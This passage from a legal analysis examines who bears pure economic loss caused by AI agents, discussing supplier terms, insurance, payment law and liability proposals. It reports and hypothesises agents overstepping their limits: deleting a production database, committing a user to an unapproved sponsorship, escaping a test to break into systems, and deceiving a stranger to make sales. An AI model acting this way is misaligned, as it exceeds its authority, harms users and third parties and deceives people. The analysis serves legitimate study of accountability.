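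In *Gamma Traders v. Merrill Lynch Commodities* (2022), a firm that traded precious metals futures sued over thousands of spoofing orders and showed that it had traded on many of the same days. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because the firm had not shown how long each false signal affected prices or that it had traded while the effect lasted. The firm might even have benefited from the spoofing. Claimants can do better if they have more evidence or the defendant has already admitted wrongdoing. JPMorgan, for example, agreed to pay $60 million to settle claims by precious metals traders after admitting to spoofing in a criminal case.

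Courts also differ on whether investors must prove that the deception influenced them personally. In securities cases, American courts can presume under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that investors relied on the market price, and therefore on public misstatements reflected in it. German courts have refused to adopt that presumption for claims under section 826. In a series of decisions about ComROAD, a technology company that had invented almost all of its sales, the Federal Court of Justice still required each investor to prove that the false figures had led him to buy.

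In a 2010 decision, France's Cour de cassation held that investors misled by company information had lost only the chance to invest differently, not the whole difference between what they paid and what the shares were later worth. If the same approach applied in Case 4 and a court found a 50% chance that a trader would otherwise have avoided the bad trade, she would receive $150 of her $300 loss.

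The traders could share the cost of reconstructing the order book, for example through an American class action. But an expert's analysis of every order and cancellation could still use up much of the $300,000 at stake.

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by obtaining compensation for everyone at once. After Tesco overstated its expected profits in 2014, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its market abuse powers to secure a compensation scheme, which Tesco estimated would cost about £85 million. Investors who had bought more shares than they sold during the affected weeks could claim 24.5 pence for each extra share, without proving they had read the misleading statement. For Case 4, such a scheme would need a separate calculation for each burst of false orders.

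## How far contracts and insurance cover the loss

Courts that refuse negligence claims for financial loss often assume that victims could have protected themselves by contract or insurance. Whether people harmed by AI agents could have done so depends on what suppliers' terms and insurers' policies cover.

### What developers and application providers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic won't pay for lost profits, business or data, and it caps its liability for everything else at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits cover negligence and apply even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss.

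OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. Users choose the agent's access and authority and must supervise it. The May 2025 version of a separate business agreement excluded indirect losses, including lost profits, and capped OpenAI's liability for other losses at 12 months' payments, but neither limit applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reports the same exclusion and cap in the version dated 1 January 2026.

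Anysphere makes Cursor (now called Grok Build), the coding agent that PocketOS used. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, customers who switch on a feature that runs the agent's code without review accept all the risks, expressly including data loss. They must also keep their own backups. The agreement excludes liability for lost data, revenue and profits, and caps other claims at 12 months' fees. As worded, it lifts the cap for gross negligence but not the exclusion for lost data. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, for customers without a master agreement, set a lower cap of six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Replit also sells a coding agent, and its August 2026 terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude even direct damages.

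Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere offer customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of someone else's claim, but only for intellectual property claims. None promises to pay if an agent deletes a database or deceives a stranger. Some indemnities protect the developer instead. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required a business that built an application on its models to cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI related to that application. If the 40 clients in Case 1 sued OpenAI and won, the application provider might have to reimburse it. Anthropic requires less, mainly that customers cover claims about data they supplied or about use that broke Anthropic's rules.

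Contract terms generally do not bind an outsider who never accepted them, but they can affect her indirectly. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the business in Case 2 passed that warning on, the lender would find it harder to show that she reasonably relied on the answer.

### Where recovery stops in Case 1

Suppose the firm deployed the agent itself under a contract like Anysphere's master agreement and paid $4,800 in the past year. The provider could argue that the contract excludes the $150,000 rebuilding bill as loss of data. If a court disagreed, the firm could still recover at most $4,800, less than 1.5% of the combined $350,000 loss, unless the provider was grossly negligent.

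The provider could try to recover its $4,800 from the developer, but that claim would not include the much larger losses of the firm and its clients. In the table, the provider is assumed to pay the full $4,800 and recover none of it. The clients' share of the loss depends on their contracts with the firm.

| Who bears the loss | Firm accepts full liability to its clients | Firm excludes clients' lost profits |
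|---|---|---|
| Clients | $0 | $200,000 |
| Firm | $345,200 | $145,200 |
| Application provider | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 |

If the firm accepts full liability and then becomes insolvent, the clients could again lose up to $200,000. So Rizzo's argument that victims can pass their claims along a chain of contracts fails here at the first supplier.

The PocketOS accident shows how such terms would apply in practice. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token that the company had not realised could do this. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Under Anysphere's current terms, which may differ from those in force in April, PocketOS would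 have had to keep its own backups and could not have claimed for revenue lost during the outage.

If a stranger's agent deleted the database and the stranger was liable, no cap would limit the firm's claim. But the stranger could recover little from the developer, because the developer's terms would limit the stranger's claim.

### When courts override the terms

All four legal systems refuse to enforce some limits on liability. They differ most on standard terms between businesses.

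| System | Is a cap in a supplier's standard terms valid? | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually, unless it is extremely unfair | Fraud and wilful harm; in many states, gross negligence |
| England | Only if it is reasonable | Fraud |
| France | Usually, unless it makes the main promise worthless or is seriously unbalanced | Wilful misconduct and gross negligence |
| Germany | Often not, if it limits liability for a basic duty to less than the typical foreseeable loss | Intent and gross negligence |

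Consumers get more protection than businesses, especially in the three European countries.

English courts decide whether a liability cap is reasonable by considering the parties' bargaining strength and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss. French courts also look at how the parties agreed the cap. In 2010 the Cour de cassation upheld a cap that protected Oracle, which had never delivered the software version it promised to Faurecia, a car parts maker. Faurecia had negotiated the contract and received a large discount. A small firm that clicked "accept" on a coding agent's terms could argue that its case is different from Faurecia's.

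German law helps the firm in Case 1 the most. If a standard clause exceeds what the law allows, a German court normally strikes out the whole clause rather than cutting it back to the legal limit. The provider's liability then has no cap, so the firm could claim its $150,000 and what it owes its clients, less a deduction for failing to keep backups.

However, a supplier can often avoid these rules by choosing another country's law. Anthropic applies Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and sends their disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Anysphere chooses the law and courts of Texas unless the customer's own law forbids it. Courts generally respect such choices in cross-border contracts between businesses, so a German firm could lose its most useful protection.

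Most of Anthropic's other customers contract under California law. In 2025 California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach. A customer would therefore need evidence of much more than a careless release to recover damages above Anthropic's cap.

### When an agent spends money

Payment law protects people's money even if no one owed them a duty of care, but the protection depends on whether the user authorised the payment. As a rule, the bank or card issuer bears most of the loss from an unauthorised payment, and the user bears the loss from an authorised one.

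In the EU and UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may bear the first €50 (£35 in the UK) if a card was lost or stolen, and the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit for debit cards is higher if the holder reports the problem late.

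These rules are framed around payments made by people. Under the American debit card rules, a payment is generally not unauthorised if the consumer gave her card to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a person for this purpose. According to the law firm Gamma Law, cited in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) on the payments news site PYMNTS, responsibility must fall on the agent's user, its developer, the platform or another legally recognised party.

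Suppose a user gives her agent a card and tells it to buy headphones for under $100.

| What happens | Is the payment authorised? | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a $90 pair she dislikes | Yes | The user, unless she can return them |
| The agent buys a $400 pair | Probably, because the bank never saw her limit | The user, unless she can return them or get a refund |
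| A thief copies the card number from the agent and uses it | No | The card issuer, which may pass the loss to the merchant |

The $400 purchase is the hardest to classify. The user could argue that she consented only to payments under $100, but the bank would reply that she gave the agent the card and that the payment passed its checks. She may also have a claim under EU and UK law, which allows a refund of some payments made through a merchant if the user did not authorise an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. Buyers there can also return most online purchases within 14 days, which leaves the merchant with the cost of the cancelled sale. American law gives her no such general right to return goods, so she would depend on the shop's returns policy.

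Companies' terms mostly put the risk on the user. OpenAI makes users responsible for their agents' transactions and tells them to report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. The grocery delivery company Instacart lets shoppers connect outside agents only at their own risk, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas. ConductAtlas compared documents from Visa, OpenAI, PayPal and others, and found no clear division of liability for unwanted purchases among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer.

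Businesses have less protection than consumers. An American bank that followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can usually treat a payment order as its customer's own, so a firm whose agent pays a fake invoice will often bear the loss. In the UK, consumers and very small businesses can recover up to £85,000 if a fraudster tricks them into making a bank transfer. It is unclear whether they can recover the money if the fraudster tricked only their agent.

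### What insurers exclude and cover

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes, so it does not help victims who have no claim. If a contract caps the application provider's liability in Case 1 at $4,800, the provider's insurer owes no more than that for the firm's claim. If the clients cannot sue the provider, the insurer owes them nothing, whatever the policy limit.

Much of the recent concern is about general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and damage to physical property. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. These exclusions change little in Case 1, because Verisk's standard form already defines tangible property to exclude electronic data. They matter more for defamation, which general liability policies often cover.

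The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professionals' and directors' liability. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. A credit-checking business whose policy contains this exclusion might have to pay the lender in Case 2 out of its own funds.

Many other policies do not mention AI. Insurers call any cover these policies give for AI losses "silent", and Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises the insurer Relm, argues that existing cyber policies and technology companies' professional liability policies already cover many AI losses. She expects insurers to revise the wording after a major loss. Until then, a policyholder may find out whether it is covered only when it makes a claim.

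The firm in Case 1 would probably do best with a cyber policy that covers its own losses, including restored data and lost income. But some policies cover only hacking, and the firm's own agent had permission to enter the system, so the firm would also need cover for system failures or operating errors. Its clients would need cover for failures at their suppliers. Such policies often pay only after a waiting period of several hours, and only for losses above a deductible that could easily exceed a $5,000 loss.

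Specialised AI cover is also available. Munich Re has insured AI systems against poor performance since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a liability policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla has advertised limits of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that tests agents before insuring them, has advertised up to $50 million. A $50 million limit would cover about 140 accidents the size of Case 1, but only a seventh of the $350 million loss if the same fault struck 1,000 firms.

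### One fault, many policyholders

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $350,000 because an agent deletes the firm's database. The insurer can expect ten losses a year, costing $3.5 million. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 0.2%, so $7 million would almost always cover the year's losses.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same agent, and there is a 1% chance a year that an update makes it delete every firm's database. The expected loss is still $3.5 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $350 million about once a century. An insurer that collected only the expected cost would need 100 years of premiums to cover that loss. Insurers therefore have to hold far more capital, buy reinsurance from other insurers, or limit what they pay when many firms are hit at once.

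The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 is the closest real precedent for an AI agent's error that harms many companies at once. Parametrix, a company that models technology failures for insurers, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Large companies' deductibles and low policy limits accounted for much of the gap. An executive at the insurance broker Aon later said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's error that caused 10,000 losses at once.

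AI agents may be harder to insure than ordinary software because insurers have little history from which to estimate the risk. Several application providers may also build on the same model, so an insurer that covers different products may still be exposed to a single fault in that model.

### Customers can bargain, outsiders cannot

There is a good case that the market works for firms that buy agents. A supplier that charges $4,800 a year could not accept a $350,000 risk from every customer at that price. Anysphere says it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits on its liability. A customer can turn off automatic execution, keep separate backups and insure its own income. Large customers can negotiate, and under Anysphere's agreement a customer's individual order form takes priority if the two conflict. Suppliers have also accepted risks that worried enough customers,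 as in 2023, when several AI companies began offering intellectual property indemnities amid concern about copyright claims.

Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike supports the same conclusion. Delta was large enough to negotiate but still accepted a cap on CrowdStrike's liability, perhaps because it preferred a cheaper contract to one that would cover more of its losses.

The law lets parties allocate risk as they see fit, but Whittaker notes that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue. A small firm has fewer choices because suppliers' standard terms are similar, but it can still read the terms, decline the product or buy insurance.

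Outsiders have no such choices about the agent. The clients in Case 1 can ask the firm for better terms, but they may not know that it uses an agent. The lender in Case 2 and the firm in Case 5 could at best buy insurance, paying premiums for a risk that someone else created. The existence of contracts is therefore a good reason to limit a deployer's tort claim against its supplier, but not to refuse a claim by someone who had no chance to bargain.

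## Proposals for new duties and stricter liability

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks existing law can cope with harm from AI, but several scholars and campaigners want the law to do more for victims. Some want courts to impose a new duty of care on developers. Others would make a business liable for its AI agent's wrongs as it is for an employee's, or would remove the need to prove fault. Removing that need would not help a victim whose kind of loss the law does not compensate, so the protection each proposal offers depends largely on how it defines harm.

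### A duty over agents that commit wrongs

Ramakrishnan wants to close the "remedial black hole" that leaves the stranger in Case 3 without a claim against the developer. He proposes a duty to take care not to create and release agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. The stranger would not have to prove that anyone at the developer meant to deceive her, but she would still have to prove that the developer was careless, for example because it never tested whether the model lies to make sales.

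Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to prevent economic loss because it would cover far more than this problem requires. He thinks even a general duty not to enable fraud would go too far. Under that duty, if a programmer taught a young person to code and the pupil then committed fraud online, the victims could routinely sue the programmer. Ramakrishnan would allow such a suit only if the programmer had strong, specific reasons to suspect the pupil. The duty he proposes therefore applies only to artificial agents, and he defends it on four grounds.

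One argument is that many developers have promised governments to guard against this kind of behaviour. Under the principle of estoppel, a court can hold people to what they have led others to rely on. Ramakrishnan concedes that a fraud victim will rarely have relied on a developer's promise to a government, but replies that governments obtained the promises partly on the public's behalf and may have held back from regulating because of them. He adds that product liability grew out of a seller's implied promise to the buyer, which courts later extended to people who had bought nothing. The argument is still weak against developers that made no such promise.

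He also argues that courts have created new torts, such as invasion of privacy, when the law fell behind ordinary moral views. He predicts, without survey evidence, that most people will agree that developers must take care not to release agents that commit serious wrongs.

Ramakrishnan also bases the duty on dependence. Courts are more willing to protect someone's money when that person depends heavily on another's care, and someone dealing with a persuasive agent depends on how carefully its developer trained and tested it. This argument supports the duty most clearly where the victim's reliance was reasonable. He leaves open whether developers should also compensate people who had no good reason to believe the agent, because that could bring back liability without a knowable limit.

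Finally, the developer made the agent, including its tendency to do wrong. This is probably his best argument because it explains why a developer should owe more than the coding teacher, who did not make the pupil.

### Moore v. PJT Partners

Ramakrishnan cites a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which usually restricts liability for pure economic loss. Andrew Caspersen worked for the investment bank PJT Partners. According to the lawsuit, he diverted an $8.1 million fee that a client owed the bank and lost the money trading. When colleagues asked about the fee, he gave them a false explanation. He then used his work email and the bank's letterhead to persuade a charitable foundation to put $25 million into a fake investment, and used part of that money to pay the bank the missing fee. Caspersen pleaded guilty to fraud but did not repay the foundation, which sued the bank for negligently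 supervising him.

As Judge Cannataro explained in *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023), such a claim has three requirements:

- The employer knew, or should have known, that the employee tended to behave in the way that caused the harm.
- It knew, or should have known, that it could control the employee and needed to do so.
- The employee committed the wrong on the employer's premises, or with property or resources that came with the job.

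Caspersen's heavy drinking and obsessive trading at work did not put the bank on notice, because earlier conduct gives notice only if it resembles the harm. The missing fee and his implausible excuse might have given it notice. The foundation also did not have to be the bank's customer.

The court split five to two, as Wiessner reported in *Investment bank may be liable for ex-partner's $25 million fraud* (2023). The dissent objected that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss. Because the lawsuit was at an early stage, the majority assumed the foundation's allegations were true and did not decide whether the bank had been careless.

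The notice requirement applies well to developers. If a company's own tests show that its model deceives people to reach its goals, the company knows about a tendency that closely resembles the harm in Case 3. Ramakrishnan adds that the bank only hired Caspersen, whereas a developer makes its agent.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Caspersen committed a crime, which an AI agent can't legally do, so a court would first have to accept Ramakrishnan's comparison with a human. The bank could also watch Caspersen at work, while a developer may be unable to see what its model does on someone else's computers. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reads the decision as extending the duty to prospective customers (*New York Expands Scope of Negligent Supervision and Retention Claims Against Employers*, 2023). The stranger in Case 3 may have been a prospective customer of the shop, but she was not one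 of the developer's. The decision may therefore help her more against the shop than against the developer, if the shopkeeper had some warning that the agent was lying.

### How far the duty could extend

Ramakrishnan would also consider borrowing from other areas of law. Suppose a model repeatedly enters a firm's database without damaging it, and the firm spends heavily on investigating. Under *Intel v. Hamidi*, the firm has no claim in trespass, but a court could base a new duty of care on the federal hacking statute. The firm in Case 5 could then recover its $80,000 from a careless developer without proving that anyone intended the intrusion.

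Case 1 is harder because an employee who deletes a database by mistake while fixing a login fault commits no crime, so a duty modelled on criminal law would not cover an agent that does the same. Ramakrishnan mentions that courts could instead require developers to take care not to cause financial loss by releasing a model that violates clear safety expectations held by consumers or third parties. This duty might cover Case 1, since a firm that uses a coding agent surely expects it not to delete the backups.

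The 40 clients may never have heard of the agent, but they expect their supplier's software not to erase their bookings. If that expectation counts, it is unclear why their own customers' expectations should not. The alternative covers more of the loss in Case 1, but it comes closer to the general duty that Ramakrishnan rejects. Courts would need a further limit, such as Stapleton's requirement that the defendant be able to estimate the size of the group.

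### Proving carelessness from a malfunction

Even if the developer owed her a duty, the stranger in Case 3 would have to show what it did wrong. The company holds the evidence, and she may struggle to find an expert to explain it. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models independently, and make up most of their staff. These former employees may still own shares in the companies, and they need the companies' permission to test the models.

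He therefore proposes a malfunction rule. A victim who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts could treat behaviour as a malfunction if it would be seriously unlawful for a human or violates a clear safety expectation.

The rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The older version applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, which is rarely true when other companies have built the model into their products. A newer version applies if accidents of this kind ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were careless.

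A developer could object that even a well-tested model will sometimes lie. If a model deceives someone in one conversation in 100,000, a single lie reveals little about how carefully the company tested it. But the jury could reject the inference, and the developer could present its test records. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it took care. The objection has more force against that version, because a careful company with poor records could lose.

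### Making the principal answer for the agent

If a shop's employee defrauds a customer to increase sales, the shop usually has to pay even if its owner did nothing wrong. Customers should arguably have the same protection when the shop replaces that employee with software.

*Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner, 2023) builds on this comparison. One of its examples is a lawsuit by Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon who claimed $23 million from an investment broker. A computer called K1, which was supposed to predict American share prices from the mood of investors online, lost more than $20 million in a single day in February 2018. Beckers and Teubner argue that nobody has to compensate such a loss if the people involved did everything the law required of them.

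Their solution in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* is vicarious liability, under which the user or operator of an autonomous software agent would be liable for its wrongful decisions. The agent would have limited legal capacity, so that its decision could count as a wrong. The revised German edition of the book, Beckers and Teubner's *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), applies the same idea to contracts. A business that uses an agent to perform a contract would be liable for the agent's failures as it is for a human helper's.

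They would not apply this rule to every AI accident. Where people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the whole network behind the work would be liable. Where many systems cause a loss by reacting to one another, as in the American "flash crash" of 2010, a fund financed by the industry would pay. In Case 4, one agent's misleading orders cause the loss, so its deployer would be the natural defendant. If a hundred trading agents had together driven prices down without any breaking a rule, the traders would claim from the fund instead.

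#### What would count as the agent's wrong

Ramakrishnan objects to using vicarious liability for carelessness because a court would have to decide whether the model was careless, when it should be deciding whether the developer was. In his example, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court could perhaps call it negligent. If it copied the answer from a database supplied by its developer, the model may have behaved reasonably, in which case the developer would not be vicariously liable, even if it had chosen the database carelessly.

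Comparing the model's error rate with that of human professionals would give a court a workable test only for a while. If almost every doctor relies on the same model, its error rate can hardly be worse than theirs. For a general-purpose agent that runs a household or builds a website, there may be no comparable group of people.

Vicarious liability also depends on the agent acting for its principal. An agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud someone in an unrelated conversation, which would probably fall outside its job. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no continuing control over it, and Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that trained a young person who later does wrong while working for someone else. Neither objection applies to the shopkeeper in Case 3, whose agent lied to do the job he gave it.

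Treating the agent like an employee would do little for the clients in Case 1, because in England and most American states an employee who carelessly deleted the database would owe them no duty in tort.

#### Rewarding loose control

Employers are generally liable for the wrongs of employees, whose work they control, but not for those of independent contractors, who choose their own methods. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns against simply applying this distinction to AI, because an operator would then be less likely to be liable the more freedom its agent had. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

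Beckers and Teubner's version largely avoids this problem because it bases liability on the decision to delegate. A shopkeeper who never looks at what the agent writes has still delegated the sales to it.

Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A court would consider who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design and who had the money to take precautions or pay compensation. In Case 3, this points to the developer more than the shopkeeper. However, courts do not usually treat wealth as a reason for liability, so taking resources into account would probably need legislation.

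Kolt prefers another rule from agency law for deciding when someone should be liable, which makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. This is close to the claim against PJT Partners. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would make developers, who profit from advanced AI, pay even for accidents that careful testing could not have prevented. Ramakrishnan lists Gabriel Weil among the many scholars who would replace much or all of negligence law for AI. The full title of Weil's forthcoming article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, also mentions strict liability and punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's compensation.

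American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. But the American Law Institute's Restatement limits that rule to physical harm. If courts extended the rule to advanced AI while keeping that limit, the firm in Case 1 could claim without proving carelessness, provided its data counted as property. The clients and the stranger in Case 3 would still have no claim.

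Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer would have to pay for harm done with its model but could not charge for all the model's benefits to outsiders, so the developer might withhold useful abilities. Beckers and Teubner object that strict liability can make an operator pay for risks that programmers or manufacturers created. A legislature can address Beckers and Teubner's objection by choosing carefully whom to hold liable, as one recent proposal does.

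#### The model bills of July 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published draft laws for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable and exempt independent deployers and application providers. Developers could not use contracts to avoid this liability or pass it on to their customers.

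However, this bill covers only catastrophic harm, which means one of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of an asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety.

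The $350,000 loss in Case 1 is far below these thresholds. At $150,000 per firm, an agent would have to delete the databases of about 6,700 firms in a year to cause $1 billion of property damage. The deleted data would count only if a court treated it as property, and the clients' lost trade would not count.

Infrastructure is the one item that could include purely financial harm. If an agent shut down a state's main payment network for two days without damaging anything, this would probably qualify as catastrophic harm, and anyone "suffering catastrophic harm" could sue. But the bill does not specify whether a shop that lost two days' sales has suffered that harm itself or only a consequence of it.

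The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such thresholds. It would treat powerful AI models as products, even when customers use them online, and their developers as manufacturers. Application providers and deployers could share the liability if they contributed to the harm. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether people could realistically have stopped it, given how fast it acted and whether its actions were reversible. The speed of the PocketOS agent, which needed only nine seconds, would count towards a finding of defect. If a developer failed to produce the safety records that the bill requires it to keep for six years, the court could hold that failure against the developer.

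The bill's opening findings mention the state's economic welfare, but its operative sections do not define harm. They leave each state's existing product liability law in place, and in most states that law follows *East River* and excludes pure economic loss. The stranger in Case 3 and the clients in Case 1 would therefore gain nothing from the bill.

If its data counted as "other property", the firm in Case 1 could probably recover its $150,000 despite the $4,800 cap, because the bill voids contract terms that waive or limit claims under it. The biggest beneficiary might therefore be a business that accepted the cap when it bought the agent.

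### Sorting cases by who planned what

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* would not apply one rule to every accident. It proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the step that caused the harm, and then ask four questions:

- Did a human set the overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step fall within the agent's permissions and stated abilities?
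- Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples is a purely financial loss. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not afford this and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, so the user is generally not responsible for its methods. The developer or supplier of the tool may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

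Yao compares an agent that abandons its user's goal and pursues another to an employee who leaves work on a "frolic" of his own, for which the employer is not liable. Yao would likewise release the user from liability, but would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design. If a person acts on an agent's advice, responsibility would depend largely on whether the agent made its sources and uncertainty clear.

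Kolt's concern applies here too, because a user who gives an agent a vague goal and doesn't supervise it could escape liability for its methods. Yao would reduce this advantage through comparative fault, so that a user who knowingly gave an agent unlimited authority to make contracts would bear part of the loss. Another weakness is that the company most likely to be sued often controls the log, so Yao would let courts treat missing or unreliable records as evidence against that company.

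For pure economic loss, the main difficulty is that Yao's test divides responsibility among possible defendants but doesn't create a duty to protect an outsider's money. In Case 3, the lies were a means to the shopkeeper's goal, which suggests that the developer or application provider is responsible. But if the stranger sued over a defective design, she would still face the economic loss rule.

### Cases 1 and 3 under each proposal

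The table assumes American law and, in Case 1, that the firm itself deployed the agent and the agent deleted the database by mistake. It leaves out contract claims that current law allows.

| Proposal | Case 1: firm's $150,000 | Case 1: clients' $200,000 | Case 3: stranger's $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty based on crimes and intentional torts | No | No | Yes, from a careless developer |
| Duty based on safety expectations | Possibly, from a careless developer | Possibly, if their expectations count | Yes, from a careless developer |
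| Liability of the agent's user or operator | No, because the firm is the user | No new tort claim | Yes, from the shopkeeper |
| Ability to prevent and pay | Points to the developer or application provider, but creates no clear claim | Same | Same |
| Existing strict liability extended to AI | Only if data counts as property | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm bill | No | No | No |
| Product liability bill | Only if data counts as property and the model was defective | No | No |
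| Test based on the log | Points to the developer or application provider, less the firm's share of fault | No new duty | Points to the developer or application provider, but creates no new duty |

The results change if a stranger's agent breaks into the firm's systems and deletes the database. A person who did this deliberately would commit a crime, so Ramakrishnan's main duty would apply. The firm could then recover from a careless developer whether or not its data counted as property. The clients could argue that a duty borrowed from the hacking statute should protect them as well, because *Theofel* let people sue under that statute over data stored on someone else's machines. Under Beckers and Teubner's rule, the stranger would have to pay the firm even if he had supervised the agent carefully, though the firm would recover little if he had no money.

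## Which rules give developers reason to invest in safety

Each of these proposals would move a loss from the victim to someone else. Whether it would also prevent accidents depends on what a company expects to pay for them and what it would cost to avoid them. In the simple model economists usually start with, a company buys a precaution if it costs less than the liability it avoids, and society gains if the precaution costs less than the harm it avoids. If liability is lower than the harm, the company will turn down some precautions that society would want, and if liability is higher, it will buy some that aren't worth their cost.

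Suppose one company both develops a coding agent and sells it. Every year its agents cause 60 accidents like Case 1, and a safeguard that holds each deletion until a person confirms it would prevent all of them. An accident costs the firm $150,000 and its clients $200,000. If rivals pick up half of the clients' lost trade, society loses $250,000 per accident, or $15 million a year. The liability that the safeguard avoids depends on the legal rule:

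- $0.6 million if contracts cap each firm's claim at $10,000 and the clients cannot sue
- $9 million if each firm recovers its rebuilding cost and the clients recover nothing
- $21 million if firms and clients recover everything they lost.

| Annual cost of the safeguard | Does society gain? | Bought if it avoids $0.6 million? | Bought if it avoids $9 million? | Bought if it avoids $21 million? |
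|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| $12 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| $18 million | No | No | No | Yes |

The cap causes the largest loss. It leads the company to reject a $3 million safeguard that would save society $15 million, for a net loss of $12 million a year. Rejecting the $12 million safeguard or buying the $18 million one loses only $3 million.

The company buys the $18 million safeguard only under strict liability. Schweizer's work suggests that negligence avoids that waste if courts set the standard of care correctly. American courts often use a test named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. A court that put the harm at $15 million would not find the company careless for omitting the safeguard. But because the rivals who gained are not parties to the case,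 a court might count only the claimants' losses of $21 million and find the same decision careless.

### What the company would pay in each country

None of the three figures describes one country's law in all circumstances. A cap matters if the firm bought the agent, but not if the company's agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of a firm that had no contract with the company. The table assumes that victims always sue, prove fault and causation, and collect damages. It also assumes that the firm's own terms validly exclude its clients' lost profits.

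| System | The firm bought the agent on standard terms | The agent escaped from a test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.6 million | $9 million if the data counts as property, otherwise $0 |
| England | $0.6 million if the cap is reasonable, otherwise $9 million | $9 million if the data counts as property, otherwise $0 |
| Germany | $9 million if German law governs the contract | $9 million if the firm owned the disk, otherwise $0 |
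| France | $0.6 million | $21 million |

France's broad rule gives the company no more reason to take care towards its own customers than American law does, because customers who sue for breach of contract are bound by the contract's liability cap. German law gives it more reason, since German courts often strike out such caps. If the firm owed its clients their lost profits, it could pass those claims on, and the German figure would approach $21 million.

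Whether victims can prove fault can change these results as much as the choice of country. If French victims could prove fault in only half of the accidents, the company would expect to pay $10.5 million and would reject the $12 million safeguard. Some clients may also decide that $5,000 is not worth a lawsuit. If half of them did not sue, liability would fall from $21 million to $15 million, which happens to equal the loss to society.

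### When the developer only supplies the model

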